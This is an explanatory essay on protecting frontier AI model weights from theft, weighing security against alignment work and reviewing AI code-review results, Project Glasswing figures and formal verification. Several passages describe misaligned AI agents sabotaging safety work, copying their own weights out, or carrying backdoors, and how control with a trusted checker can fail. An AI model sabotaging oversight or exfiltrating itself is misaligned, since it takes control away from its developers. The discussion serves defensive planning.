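People sometimes confuse two arguments for government help. The first is that developers face obstacles they couldn't overcome just by spending more. Thiergart said that SL5, unlike the levels below it, requires industry and government to build a solution together. No developer can pass a law on vetting or order a chip maker to change its design, and some of the best network encryption equipment is available only to the government and its contractors.

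The other argument is about incentives. According to Nevo, a company bears only a fraction of the harm if an attacker compromises its systems, and one that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind rivals that don't. Stein-Perlman agrees that acting alone would make a developer less competitive, except perhaps in winning government work, and adds that SL5 would slow development. In a separate report on how the US government might promote better security at AI companies, RAND also lists competitive pressure among the problems with relying on voluntary commitments.

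Delay could cost more than shielding. Duke University's *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center* cites an estimate that a one-gigawatt AI data center brings in $29 million a day, and that a six-month change in its schedule can make a difference of more than $2 billion. At $29 million a day, the center earns about $10.6 billion a year before costs. A company with several such centers could perhaps spend tens of billions of dollars on secure facilities over a few years, but it would have more trouble justifying to its investors a data center that opened six months after a competitor's.

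Agreement among developers would ease this pressure, but Stein-Perlman points out that a company can't easily demonstrate its security level, even if it wants to, so its competitors will suspect it of cutting corners. He therefore suggests a smaller first step, in which each developer would publish the level of security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, and say openly when it falls short.

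### What developers have promised

Stein-Perlman read the safety policies that the three leading developers had before Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. He concluded that the developers planned only for SL3 or SL4, even for very powerful AI, and would probably not follow their policies fully.

Google DeepMind came closest to using RAND's scale. It recommended that the whole industry adopt levels from about SL2 to about SL4 depending on what a model could do, with SL4 applying once people were basically no longer involved in AI research. The company said that whether it followed these recommendations itself might depend on whether others did. OpenAI defined a "High" standard, which looked to Stein-Perlman like SL2 or slightly better, and promised to define a "Critical" one later. It didn't say which attackers the "High" standard should stop. Both descriptions are based on the older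 texts, and either company may have promised more since.

Anthropic's older policy was more specific about attackers. Its standard at the time, ASL-3, aimed to stop most of them but excluded state programs that targeted the company specifically. In May 2025 Anthropic also widened the exception for insiders, from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The company promised that a later standard, ASL-4, would protect against theft by state-level attackers, but Stein-Perlman found this hard to believe without a plan. All three developers kept the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones.

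Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 24, 2026, the company now publishes a roadmap of dated safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Since version 3.2, in April, the trust that oversees the company can request outside review of those reports. If the reviewers get to examine Anthropic's security, this could address part of Stein-Perlman's complaint that outsiders can't see how secure a developer is.

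In its roadmap as of October 19, 2026, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as its current ones, but says it can't guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Its main security goal is to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by July 1, 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centers to that effort because it is building more of its own. The goals can change, though the company says it will try not to weaken one merely because it failed to meet it. It expects to have met most of the goals by the time its AI can automate research. If that happens in early 2027, the main security goal's deadline will be several months too late.

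Anthropic has also become less sure of the isolated network that the SL5 draft depends on. In May 2026 it was skeptical that such networks were feasible within the next one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It was somewhat more hopeful in its October update. It plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, and has started putting the necessary controls into its production systems. But most of the effort went into prototype environments that measure how much isolation would reduce productivity. Anthropic left matching physical security controls for later "in favor of other work," although Stein-Perlman would have a developer start that kind of measure first.

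## The dispute over whether security should get AI labor first

Anthropic put off some of its physical security work to free people for other things, and developers will face the same kind of choice on a larger scale with AI labor. A developer could assign its AI agents to harden its network, check whether its next model can be trusted, or build that model. The writers who disagree about the order all take theft seriously, but they differ over how well a developer could protect its weights and how much it would have to give up to do so.

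### Why theft might come first

In *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay from his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that better security may be the most important thing to work on now. In the scenario that worries him most, China steals a model that can do AI research by itself, just before AI progress speeds up dramatically. China could then use the model to automate its own research, however far behind it had been, and the United States would lose its lead.

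Aschenbrenner wants the United States to keep its lead mainly so that authoritarian states don't gain a decisive military advantage. He adds that a lead of one or two years would give a developer a reasonable chance of getting safety right, while a lead of one or two months would force it to rush through the most dangerous period without room for caution, even if it still finished first. The safety argument assumes that the developer would use its lead to work on safety. If it would only use the time to build stronger models sooner, theft would reduce safety less than Aschenbrenner supposes.

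A stolen model also loses its developer's safeguards. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that weak security could undermine alignment work, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the danger starts with less capable models than the one in Aschenbrenner's scenario. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, he disputed the claim that theft doesn't affect the risks from an AI that can do an entry-level researcher's work. Such an AI would be fast, cheap, and superhuman at some narrow tasks, so a careless or hostile group that obtained it could seriously speed up its own AI research. He also worried that thieves who wanted a model for its commercial value might let it spread widely, making it easier for others to use it for help with weapons. If he is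 right, theft could be the first risk to become pressing, well before AI can run a whole research program.

### An 80 to 90 percent standard

*When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a plan for a developer whose AI has become superhuman at coding and mathematical proof. The author would first use the AI to harden defenses, perhaps by writing a secure operating system and attacking the developer's own systems to find vulnerabilities before anyone else does. The same step includes control, meaning methods for getting useful work out of an AI that may be misaligned. The AI would work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, only after that. The author put hardening and control first because they are practical and could be ready in time.

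One commenter thought even this plan gave security too little weight. The commenter wanted the developer to have SL5 protection for its weights once AI made AI research ten times faster. Soon afterwards, the commenter wanted it to protect its algorithmic secrets equally well and prevent unauthorized internal use, such as a foreign state running weapons research on the developer's chips. The commenter acknowledged that full protection might matter less if AI multiplied only research labor and progress depended mostly on other things, but still wanted SL5 in that case.

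When asked what this standard meant, the commenter said that a top-priority Chinese effort, among the three most important cyberattacks of its year, should fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two years. This standard covers a single operation. If three states each mounted one with an independent 10 to 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be between 27 and 49 percent.

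Another commenter, jbash, who had left what they called the formal security world, did not believe any developer could meet the standard. At first jbash took "top priority" to mean a priority of the whole Chinese state, as important as the state's own survival. The first commenter then pointed to RAND's definition, which describes an attacker with 1,000 specialists and $1 billion. jbash accepted that this was a weaker attacker, but still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect "a file that's in use" against it for two years. A file in use is harder to protect than a stored one, which a developer can lock away, because the chips that run a model have to read its weights.

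jbash also predicted that no company would adopt the measures RAND describes, because the demands for isolation and for control over suppliers would put them off. In the security world, jbash had often told people that there was only one way to get the assurance they wanted. They would refuse, install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. Anthropic's recent behavior fits this prediction only in part, since the company has begun putting some isolation controls into its production systems.

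jbash therefore leaned toward limiting the harm after a theft, without describing how. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, lists one kind of work that would help in *The Checklist* (2024), his account of what a developer must get done. He suggests strengthening defenses outside the company, for instance the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, because the AI industry as a whole is very unlikely to keep dangerous capabilities under control indefinitely. AI labor could do a good deal of this. It would reduce the damage that someone could do with a stolen model, but it would not restore the developer's lead, so it doesn't help with the race that Aschenbrenner fears. jbash doubted that companies would even go this far, since they would have to admit that their preventive measures would probably fail.

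Neither commenter offered cases or data. Aschenbrenner reports an estimate from an unnamed security expert that falls between their views. The expert thought that even after a private company's crash program, China would probably get the weights if they were its top priority. Only something close to a government project could, in the expert's view, reduce its chances to single-digit percentages. The expert shares jbash's pessimism about a company acting alone, but not about what a state could do to help.

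Imperfect protection could still be valuable if the developer mainly needs it for a short time. Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of stealing the model's weights over two years, and the risk is the same every month. The chance of theft in any three months is then about 18 percent. A developer might accept those odds if it needed only three months with a new model to do crucial safety work. In practice the risk would not be constant, because a state that already had a foothold in the developer's network might copy a new model on the day training ended.

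### How much one repaired route is worth

The case for giving security AI labor also depends on how far that labor reduces the total chance of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that a state tries three independent routes to the weights. The software route succeeds with a chance of 50 percent, the insider route with 40 percent and the hardware route with 20 percent. The weights stay safe only if all three fail, so the chance of theft is:

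1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 76 percent

Now suppose AI agents repair so much code that the software route works only 10 percent of the time:

1 − (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 57 percent

The developer has removed four-fifths of the software risk, but theft is still more likely than not. Even perfect software would leave a 52 percent chance of theft. If the developer also cuts the chance of theft through insiders to 10 percent, the overall chance falls to about 35 percent.

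The software work reduces the overall risk of theft by the drop in software risk multiplied by the chance that attacks by every other route fail. In the example, that is 0.4 × 0.48, or about 19 percentage points. If the developer had dealt with insiders first, the same repairs would have reduced the risk by 0.4 × 0.72, or about 29 points. We can therefore learn little from a count of repaired bugs about how much safer the weights are, unless we also know how secure the other routes are.

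Meeting the 80 to 90 percent standard would take much more. If the three routes were equally risky, stopping the attacker 80 percent of the time would mean holding each route's chance of success to about 7 percent or less. For 90 percent, the limit would be about 3.5 percent. A developer that had cut the chance of success through software and through insiders to 10 percent each would miss the 90 percent target even if its hardware were perfectly secure.

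Real attackers don't try every route independently. If the state in the example could try only one route, it would first choose software, with a 50 percent chance of success. After the repairs, it would switch to the insider route and still have a 40 percent chance. Further work on software wouldn't lower that chance until the developer also reduced the insider risk. But one operation may need several kinds of access. A bribed employee might plant a program that needs a software flaw to reach the weights, so repairing the flaw would block the insider too. If most operations combine routes this way, software work reduces risk more than the example suggests.

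### The price in research speed

Aschenbrenner expects people to object that strict security would slow American developers too much. He replies that working at 90 percent speed and keeping a research edge is better than losing that edge because a rival steals everything. He concedes that a 10 percent slowdown could hurt a company whose competitors don't accept it too, and calls this a tragedy of the commons. But he thinks the government will eventually demand a crackdown, and that a developer starting from nothing then would lose more time than one that had tightened its security step by step.

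Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new safety policy, thinks that stopping the strongest attackers would require giving up far more than 10 percent. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he speaks for himself and not the company, he wrote that the necessary measures seem incompatible in the near term with being a "high-velocity AI development company." Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would, within two years, reach the capabilities for which the old policy seemed to require protection from state programs. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or accepting restrictions that would amount to a pause, such as releasing models only in very limited settings.

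Bowman similarly describes ASL-4, Anthropic's planned standard for protection against all but the most sophisticated state attacks, as roughly the most the company could do without heavily interfering with its research and products. SL5 requires stronger security than ASL-4.

Whether the software repairs are worthwhile depends heavily on how much they slow research, as a rough extension of the example shows. Suppose a developer values its edge at its research speed multiplied by its chance of keeping the weights. Before the repairs, it works at full speed with a 24 percent chance of keeping them. The repairs raise that chance to about 43 percent, so they are worthwhile if the developer keeps at least 56 percent of its speed. Aschenbrenner's 10 percent slowdown easily meets this threshold, while a pause lasting years does not. The calculation leaves out the benefit of more time for safety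 and the risk that a slower developer loses its edge to competitors without any theft.

Karnofsky is more worried about those competitors than Aschenbrenner is. Aschenbrenner considers what would be best if every American developer accepted the same friction, while Karnofsky considers what Anthropic should do by itself. He believes some companies close behind would treat its slowdown as an opportunity. He might favor slowing down if he were sure the rest of the industry would too, but he doesn't find that plausible. Anthropic's new policy reflects this reasoning. It drops the commitment to pause and, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, lists RAND's SL4 among its recommendations for the whole industry.

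Karnofsky has an interest in the answer. His wife is Anthropic's president and a co-founder, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, according to the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. But jbash also thought that the necessary security, if possible at all, would basically shut a developer down and leave the field to companies without such security.

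Karnofsky used to put more emphasis on protecting weights. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) includes his explanation of why information security could be the issue that decides humanity's future. In 2026 he still called weight security extremely important, but said he had a better sense of how hard it was to achieve against the strongest attackers. He worried that Anthropic's focus on weights had led it to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements that would help against a wider range of threats. AI labor may be well suited to those improvements because they are numerous and fairly simple. So even someone who accepts Karnofsky's argument could give security a large share of AI labor, as long as the aim was broad protection.

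Karnofsky also described a side effect of making security a condition for further progress. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher capability threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked those capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments. A rule that puts security first works only if developers are honest about when they need it, but the threat of a pause gave Anthropic a reason to understate that need.

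### Whether alignment should come first

One argument for putting AI labor into alignment first is that a model can endanger its developer even if its weights never leave the developer's servers. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), AI agents with the wrong goals could sabotage safety work or set up an unauthorized copy of a model on those servers.

Bowman's checklist comes close to this position. He wants developers to largely solve alignment for the first AI systems that can replace people in remote jobs, and to do so before those systems exist. He thinks some remaining risk is tolerable because developers won't yet trust these systems with the most important decisions, and will probably catch bad behavior before it causes a global catastrophe. Security for weights is ninth on his list, well after alignment. But he doesn't present the list as a ranking,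 and he expects these systems to need protection from all but the most sophisticated state attacks. So he treats alignment as a core task but doesn't say that security should wait for it.

Another reason to start with alignment is practical, since a developer has to trust AI workers before letting them handle its security. An agent that can rewrite access rules could also leave a hole in them. The LessWrong plan partly avoids this problem by putting control in the same step as hardening. If the developer limits what each agent can do and has a more trusted model check the work, it can use agents whose goals it isn't sure of. The plan warns that control fails when the most capable model is too far ahead of the most trusted one.

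Alignment work can't replace security either, since a thief can retrain a well-behaved model. Suppose, for simplicity, that a good outcome requires avoiding both theft and misalignment, and that the two risks are independent. Cutting the chance of theft from 76 to 57 percent raises the chance of a good outcome by about 17 percentage points if the model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, but by less than 10 points if that chance is 50 percent. As with the three routes, progress on one problem is worth more when the other is under control. This favors dividing the labor between them, unless one is much easier to reduce.

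### Where the work overlaps and where it competes

Developers don't always have to choose, because some defenses work against both a foreign state and the developer's own model. Aschenbrenner calls security the first line of defense against misaligned AI, and suggests building and testing dangerous systems on machines with no outside connection. Like a hacker, a model trying to copy itself out would need access to its weights and a path to the outside world. The table lists some uses of AI labor and whom each would hinder.

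| Use of AI labor | Effect on a state thief | Effect on a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software around the weights | Closes hacking routes | Closes many of the same routes from inside |
| Writing narrow permissions | Limits what a spy or a stolen login can reach | Limits what each agent can reach |
| Reviewing logs and commands | May expose spies and stolen logins | May expose agents that exceed their task, if the reviewer is loyal |
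| Checking chips and suppliers | Finds components that someone has tampered with | Little direct effect |
| Planning shielded buildings | Blocks spying through radio waves | Little direct effect |
| Testing models for hidden goals | Little effect on theft | Addresses the danger directly |

Work against sabotage can also serve both purposes. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that security should aim to prevent backdoors and secret loyalties as well as theft. An attacker who tampers with training might add a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior triggered by a particular signal, or make the model secretly serve one person. Alignment researchers who test a model need to know that nobody has altered it in either way.

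Some security specialists already treat the two dangers as one field. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define AI security to include both protecting weights and containing malicious AI agents. They interviewed senior experts and held a workshop where 14 participants scored possible projects. Rules for what AI agents may do came third for importance. Studying how an AI might attack the systems it runs on came fifth for cost-effectiveness, which also accounted for difficulty and existing effort. The project rated most important was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which requires a government decision rather than more AI labor.

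The participants compared security projects only with one another, so their scores don't show whether security should come before alignment. Gekker and colleagues disclose that some of them work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring of AI agents. Independent reviewers checked whether those interests had influenced the recommendations.

Where security and alignment work don't overlap, AI labor may not be the scarcest resource. According to the 80,000 Hours summary of Karnofsky's interview, AIs about as capable as people could do "millions of person-years" of work within months. One percent of one million person-years is 10,000, compared with the roughly 3,000 calculated earlier for the SL5 attacker. An hour of AI work may be worth much less than an hour of a veteran spy's, and the attacker will have AI too. Still, a developer with that much labor could give security a great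 deal of it without taking much from alignment.

Computing power would be harder to share. Greenblatt thinks computing power for experiments is one of the main drivers of algorithmic progress, and perhaps the most important, partly because it is hard to get more done by adding workers in parallel. Alignment research also requires experiments, but code review mainly requires the chips that run the AI reviewer, so security work may add relatively little to the demand for computing power.

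Security and alignment also compete for people. Karnofsky recalled that when Anthropic tried to make its models resist misuse, it needed help from many teams with other priorities. AI agents could write much of the code for a security project, but managers would still have to approve changes to systems that other staff depend on. Tighter security can also hinder alignment research, since interpretability researchers need close access to the weights. A developer could let AI agents do some of this research in a locked environment, but people would still have to check the results.

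## What AI code review and verification have found and fixed

Code review has the longest public record of any security work a developer could give to AI agents. In 2026, AI systems found tens of thousands of flaws in widely used software. How much this protects model weights depends on how many of those flaws people have fixed and how many others remain undiscovered.

### Six steps to a repair

Suppose a program on a developer's server loads files that describe models. Each file starts with the model's name and a number giving the name's length. The program reserves 256 bytes of memory for the name, but copies as many bytes as the file claims to have. An attacker who sends a file with a 4,000-byte name can overwrite the memory next to it, and perhaps take over the program. Getting rid of this flaw takes six steps:

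1. Search: the AI reads the code and notices that nothing compares the claimed length with the reserved space.
2. Confirm: it makes a file with an overlong name, runs the program on it and sees whether the program crashes.
3. Rank: it judges who could send such a file and what they would gain.
4. Patch: it adds a line that rejects names longer than 256 bytes.
5. Check the patch: it tries the bad file again, along with variations, and makes sure that ordinary files still load.
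6. Deploy: someone installs the repaired program on every server that runs it.

Of the steps in fixing software flaws, AI has sped up finding them the most. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, language models went from finding under 20 percent of flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Confirming a suspected flaw has also become cheap. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* describes a Microsoft tool that took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. At that price, a developer could check 10,000 suspected flaws for $36,000.

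AI is less reliable at ranking flaws by severity, because severity depends on how people use the program, and the code doesn't always show that. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) cites a comparison in which Anthropic's model Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

AI can draft and test patches, but someone who knows the program usually has to decide whether a patch will break something users rely on. The organization that runs the software then has to install the patch. Times Leader cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting last year.

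A frontier developer has an advantage in the last three steps because it owns much of the code and controls the servers. Companies that used Anthropic's code-scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies fixing their own code, without having to wait for volunteers.

### Anthropic's own systems

The evidence closest to weight theft comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had "found and fixed over 18,000 security issues" in its internal systems. He added that this number is typical of what AI is finding across the industry. Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, which quotes the passage, agrees and reports higher numbers from other companies that scanned their software with Anthropic's Mythos model.

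If the number is right, AI labor has already done a great deal of repair work inside a frontier developer. But Amodei doesn't break it down by severity, and an "issue" could be anything from a flaw that exposes the weights to an outdated component that no attacker can reach. He doesn't say how many issues Anthropic has found but not fixed, or how many its models may have missed. He also doesn't say whether anyone outside the company has checked the count.

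An outside auditor could fill some of these gaps with fairly little work. Examining a random sample of 200 of the 18,000 repairs would be enough to estimate the share that were serious to within about seven percentage points. Amodei's essay calls for independent audits of AI companies' risk assessments, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Thezvi supports the idea but doubts that such audits would have much force.

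OpenAI and Google have published less about repairs to their own code. When OpenAI announced its review agent Aardvark in October 2025, it said the agent had been running on its internal code for several months and had caught 92 percent of the known and planted flaws in a set of test programs. The announcement gave no count of repairs to OpenAI's own systems. Google announced a similar agent, CodeMender, the same month and reported 72 security fixes over six months, all in open-source projects.

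### Project Glasswing

Much more is public about Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. It also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet and much of its own infrastructure depend on.

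According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by May 22 the model had reported 23,019 candidate flaws in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of these serious candidates by reproducing each problem, reassessing its severity and looking for an existing fix. They concluded that 90.6 percent were real flaws and 62.4 percent were both real and serious. If the same share of the remaining serious candidates were real and serious, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers and that they had patched 75 of them.

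The project has grown since then. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source flaws of every severity | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
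| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

After the search, almost every step was limited by how fast people could work. By November, the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic says it and the firms have confirmed many flaws they haven't had time to report. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Many users may not have installed the 629 patches, so their computers may still have the flaws.

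### How good the findings are

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended, but not of most of the others.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives a harsher assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixes, and only 15 new ones in two months in which Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates. KIberblick compared this count with the dashboard's 629. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger number better measures repairs, but it is still small next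 to the number of candidates.

VulnCheck also questioned the share of findings that Anthropic calls real, which had risen to 94.2 percent by November. That share covers only the roughly 17 percent of findings that the outside firms reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the share includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. It therefore measures how often the AI is right that a flaw exists, but the developer still needs to know how often a repair makes anyone safer.

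The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a much worse experience. According to VulnCheck, they decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic described no vulnerability, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had not yet judged the other nine. However, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when professional testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical in 48 projects, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid.

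Part of the difference may come from who was judging. A tester can confirm that an odd input crashes a program, but a maintainer may know that no attacker could supply that input. Experts had also already searched curl thoroughly, which may have left fewer real flaws to find. Suppose an AI examines 10,000 suspicious places in a program, flags 90 percent of the real flaws and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless places. If 100 of the places are real flaws, almost half of its reports will be right. If only 10 are real flaws, about 8 percent of its reports will be right. A developer that keeps scanning the same code should therefore expect its staff to spend more time checking reports for each real flaw they find as the code improves, unless the AI gets better at dismissing false alarms.

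Companies that scan their own products avoid some of these delays. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the partners together had verified at least 129,000 flaws. Outsiders can't check most of that total, because partners don't have to publish what they find in their own software.

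### Why a count of repairs doesn't show what is left

A developer that has repaired 18,000 flaws can't tell from that number whether 100 or 100,000 remain. Mozilla searched Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, and two versions later it found more than ten times as many flaws with a newer model, Mythos Preview. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and some of the code was new. Even so, it would have been badly wrong to conclude from the first search that Firefox had few flaws left.

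Mythos Preview also missed flaws in other software. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) described critical flaws that an unreleased model had found in some of the most widely used browsers and operating systems. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude concatena exploit reali* (2026), version 156 of Chrome alone fixed 62 flaws found in this work.

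One way to estimate how many flaws remain comes from biology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. A developer can do the same with two separate reviews of its code, as long as the second team doesn't see the first team's results. The estimated total is

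total ≈ (flaws in first review × flaws in second review) ÷ flaws in both

If the first review finds 600 flaws, the second finds 500, and 300 appear in both, the estimated total is 1,000. Together, the two reviews found 800 different flaws, so about 200 remain undiscovered.

The method assumes that flaws found in the first review are no more likely than others to be found in the second. This is probably false for AI reviewers, because the same flaws tend to be easy for all of them. If a program has 500 easy flaws and 500 hard ones, and two AI models each find 90 percent of the easy flaws and 10 percent of the hard ones, each model finds 500 flaws. About 410 of these are found by both, so the formula gives a total of about 610. The models have found 590 different flaws between them, so the developer concludes that only 20 are left, when there are actually 410. Nearly all of these are hard flaws,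 the kind a patient state-level attacker is most likely to look for. It would help to use reviewers that work in different ways, such as another company's model, a human team, or software that feeds a program millions of random inputs.

In practice, different finders do discover some of the same flaws. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reports that Google and Anthropic both found the same flaw in software that starts up many servers. Anthropic has shortened the time maintainers get before it publishes a flaw because it now expects different models to rediscover each other's finds often, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). But nobody has published two complete lists from independent searches of the same code, so outsiders can't apply the formula.

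Anthropic's ledger marks a finding as a duplicate when it is the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. The number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. VulnCheck took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but Anthropic's definition doesn't support that reading. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence that others were finding the same flaws.

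### A contest with planted flaws

A developer can also plant flaws in its code and see how many the reviewers find. The largest public test of this kind is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems had to find and repair, without human help, flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source programs. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to produce an input that triggered it. A patch had to stop that input from triggering the flaw without breaking the program.

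Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. Each task cost about $152 on average. The systems also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11.

The 86 percent is the systems' combined score, so a developer that ran only one of them should have expected less. The CyberGym results suggest that the models of 2026 are much better. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because the organizers had to think of them, and the hardest natural flaws are ones nobody has thought of.

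The result still gives a rough idea of what a high score would leave behind. Suppose Anthropic's review had caught the same six out of seven issues in its systems. The 18,000 repairs would then leave about 3,000 issues out of an original 21,000. Now suppose that one in 100 of these could help an attacker reach the weights, and that a state has a 2 percent chance of finding and using any particular one. Before the repairs there were 210 useful flaws, and the state was almost certain to succeed with at least one:

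1 − 0.98^210 ≈ 99 percent

After the repairs, 30 flaws remain, and the chance is still about 45 percent. To bring it down to 10 percent, the developer would have to fix all but five of the original 210. So a review that catches 86 percent of the flaws only about halves the risk from software, while one that catches 98 percent cuts it by about 90 percent. These chances are invented, but the pattern holds whenever an attacker needs just one flaw out of many. A better model may help a defender more than many more copies of the same model, if the copies keep finding the same flaws.

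A developer also keeps writing new code. If its staff and agents add 100 flaws a month and a monthly review catches half of all the flaws present, the number left after each review will settle at 100. If the review catches 90 percent, it will settle at about 11. The developer therefore has to keep using AI labor for code review, although later rounds should need less repair work than the first.

Independent attacks are the most direct test because they show whether anyone can get through, not just how many flaws exist. But building confidence this way is slow. If 30 independent teams as skilled as the real attacker all failed, the developer could be about 95 percent confident that each such attempt has less than a 10 percent chance of success. Nevo proposes one government attack test per quarter. At that pace, 30 tests would take seven and a half years, and the code would have changed many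 times by then.

### Proving that code is correct

Reviewers can miss flaws, but a developer can prove that code is free of some kinds of flaw. This is called formal verification, and RAND wants it for key hardware at SL5. People first write a specification, which is an exact mathematical statement of what a program must do. A separate program called a proof checker then confirms every step of the proof that the code meets the specification. For the program in the first example, the specification might say that it never writes outside its reserved memory, whatever file it receives. The proof would cover every possible file, not just the one with a 4,000-byte name used in a test.

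The standard example is seL4, a small kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave as their specification says. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, with about 11 spent on the proof itself and the rest on reusable methods and tools. The proof was about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code. The proof work also served as a very thorough review, finding 144 defects in the C code beyond the 16 that testing had found.

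At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying a million lines would take about 1,260 person-years. No company would pay people to do that, but it is a small fraction of the "millions of person-years" of AI labor that Karnofsky imagines. The real effort could be much greater, because the seL4 team designed its kernel to be easy to verify, and ordinary software has many more parts that affect each other. Linux has tens of millions of lines and changes every day. A developer would therefore probably verify a small core that guards the weights, and design its systems so that their security depends on as little other code as possible.

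Another reason proofs suit AI labor is that the developer mainly has to trust the proof checker, which rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it. When an AI instead reviews code and reports that it found nothing, the developer has to trust the AI's skill and honesty. Even an AI with hidden goals could do useful work on proofs, as long as people made sure that it had not weakened the specification or added its own assumptions.

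### What AI-written proofs have achieved

Language models were already good at small proofs in 2025. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) collected 12,504 specifications and tested whether models could write code and prove that it met them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language in which software fills in much of the proof automatically, 44 percent in Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, where the author usually has to write more of the proof. On an older set of Dafny tasks, in which the models had to write only the proof, the best score had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. Most of these programs were short exercises, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models could write proofs for something as large as seL4.

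*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, describes a 2026 experiment that came closer to real software. With little human guidance, Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. It then proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original data. Claude had no special training for this kind of work.

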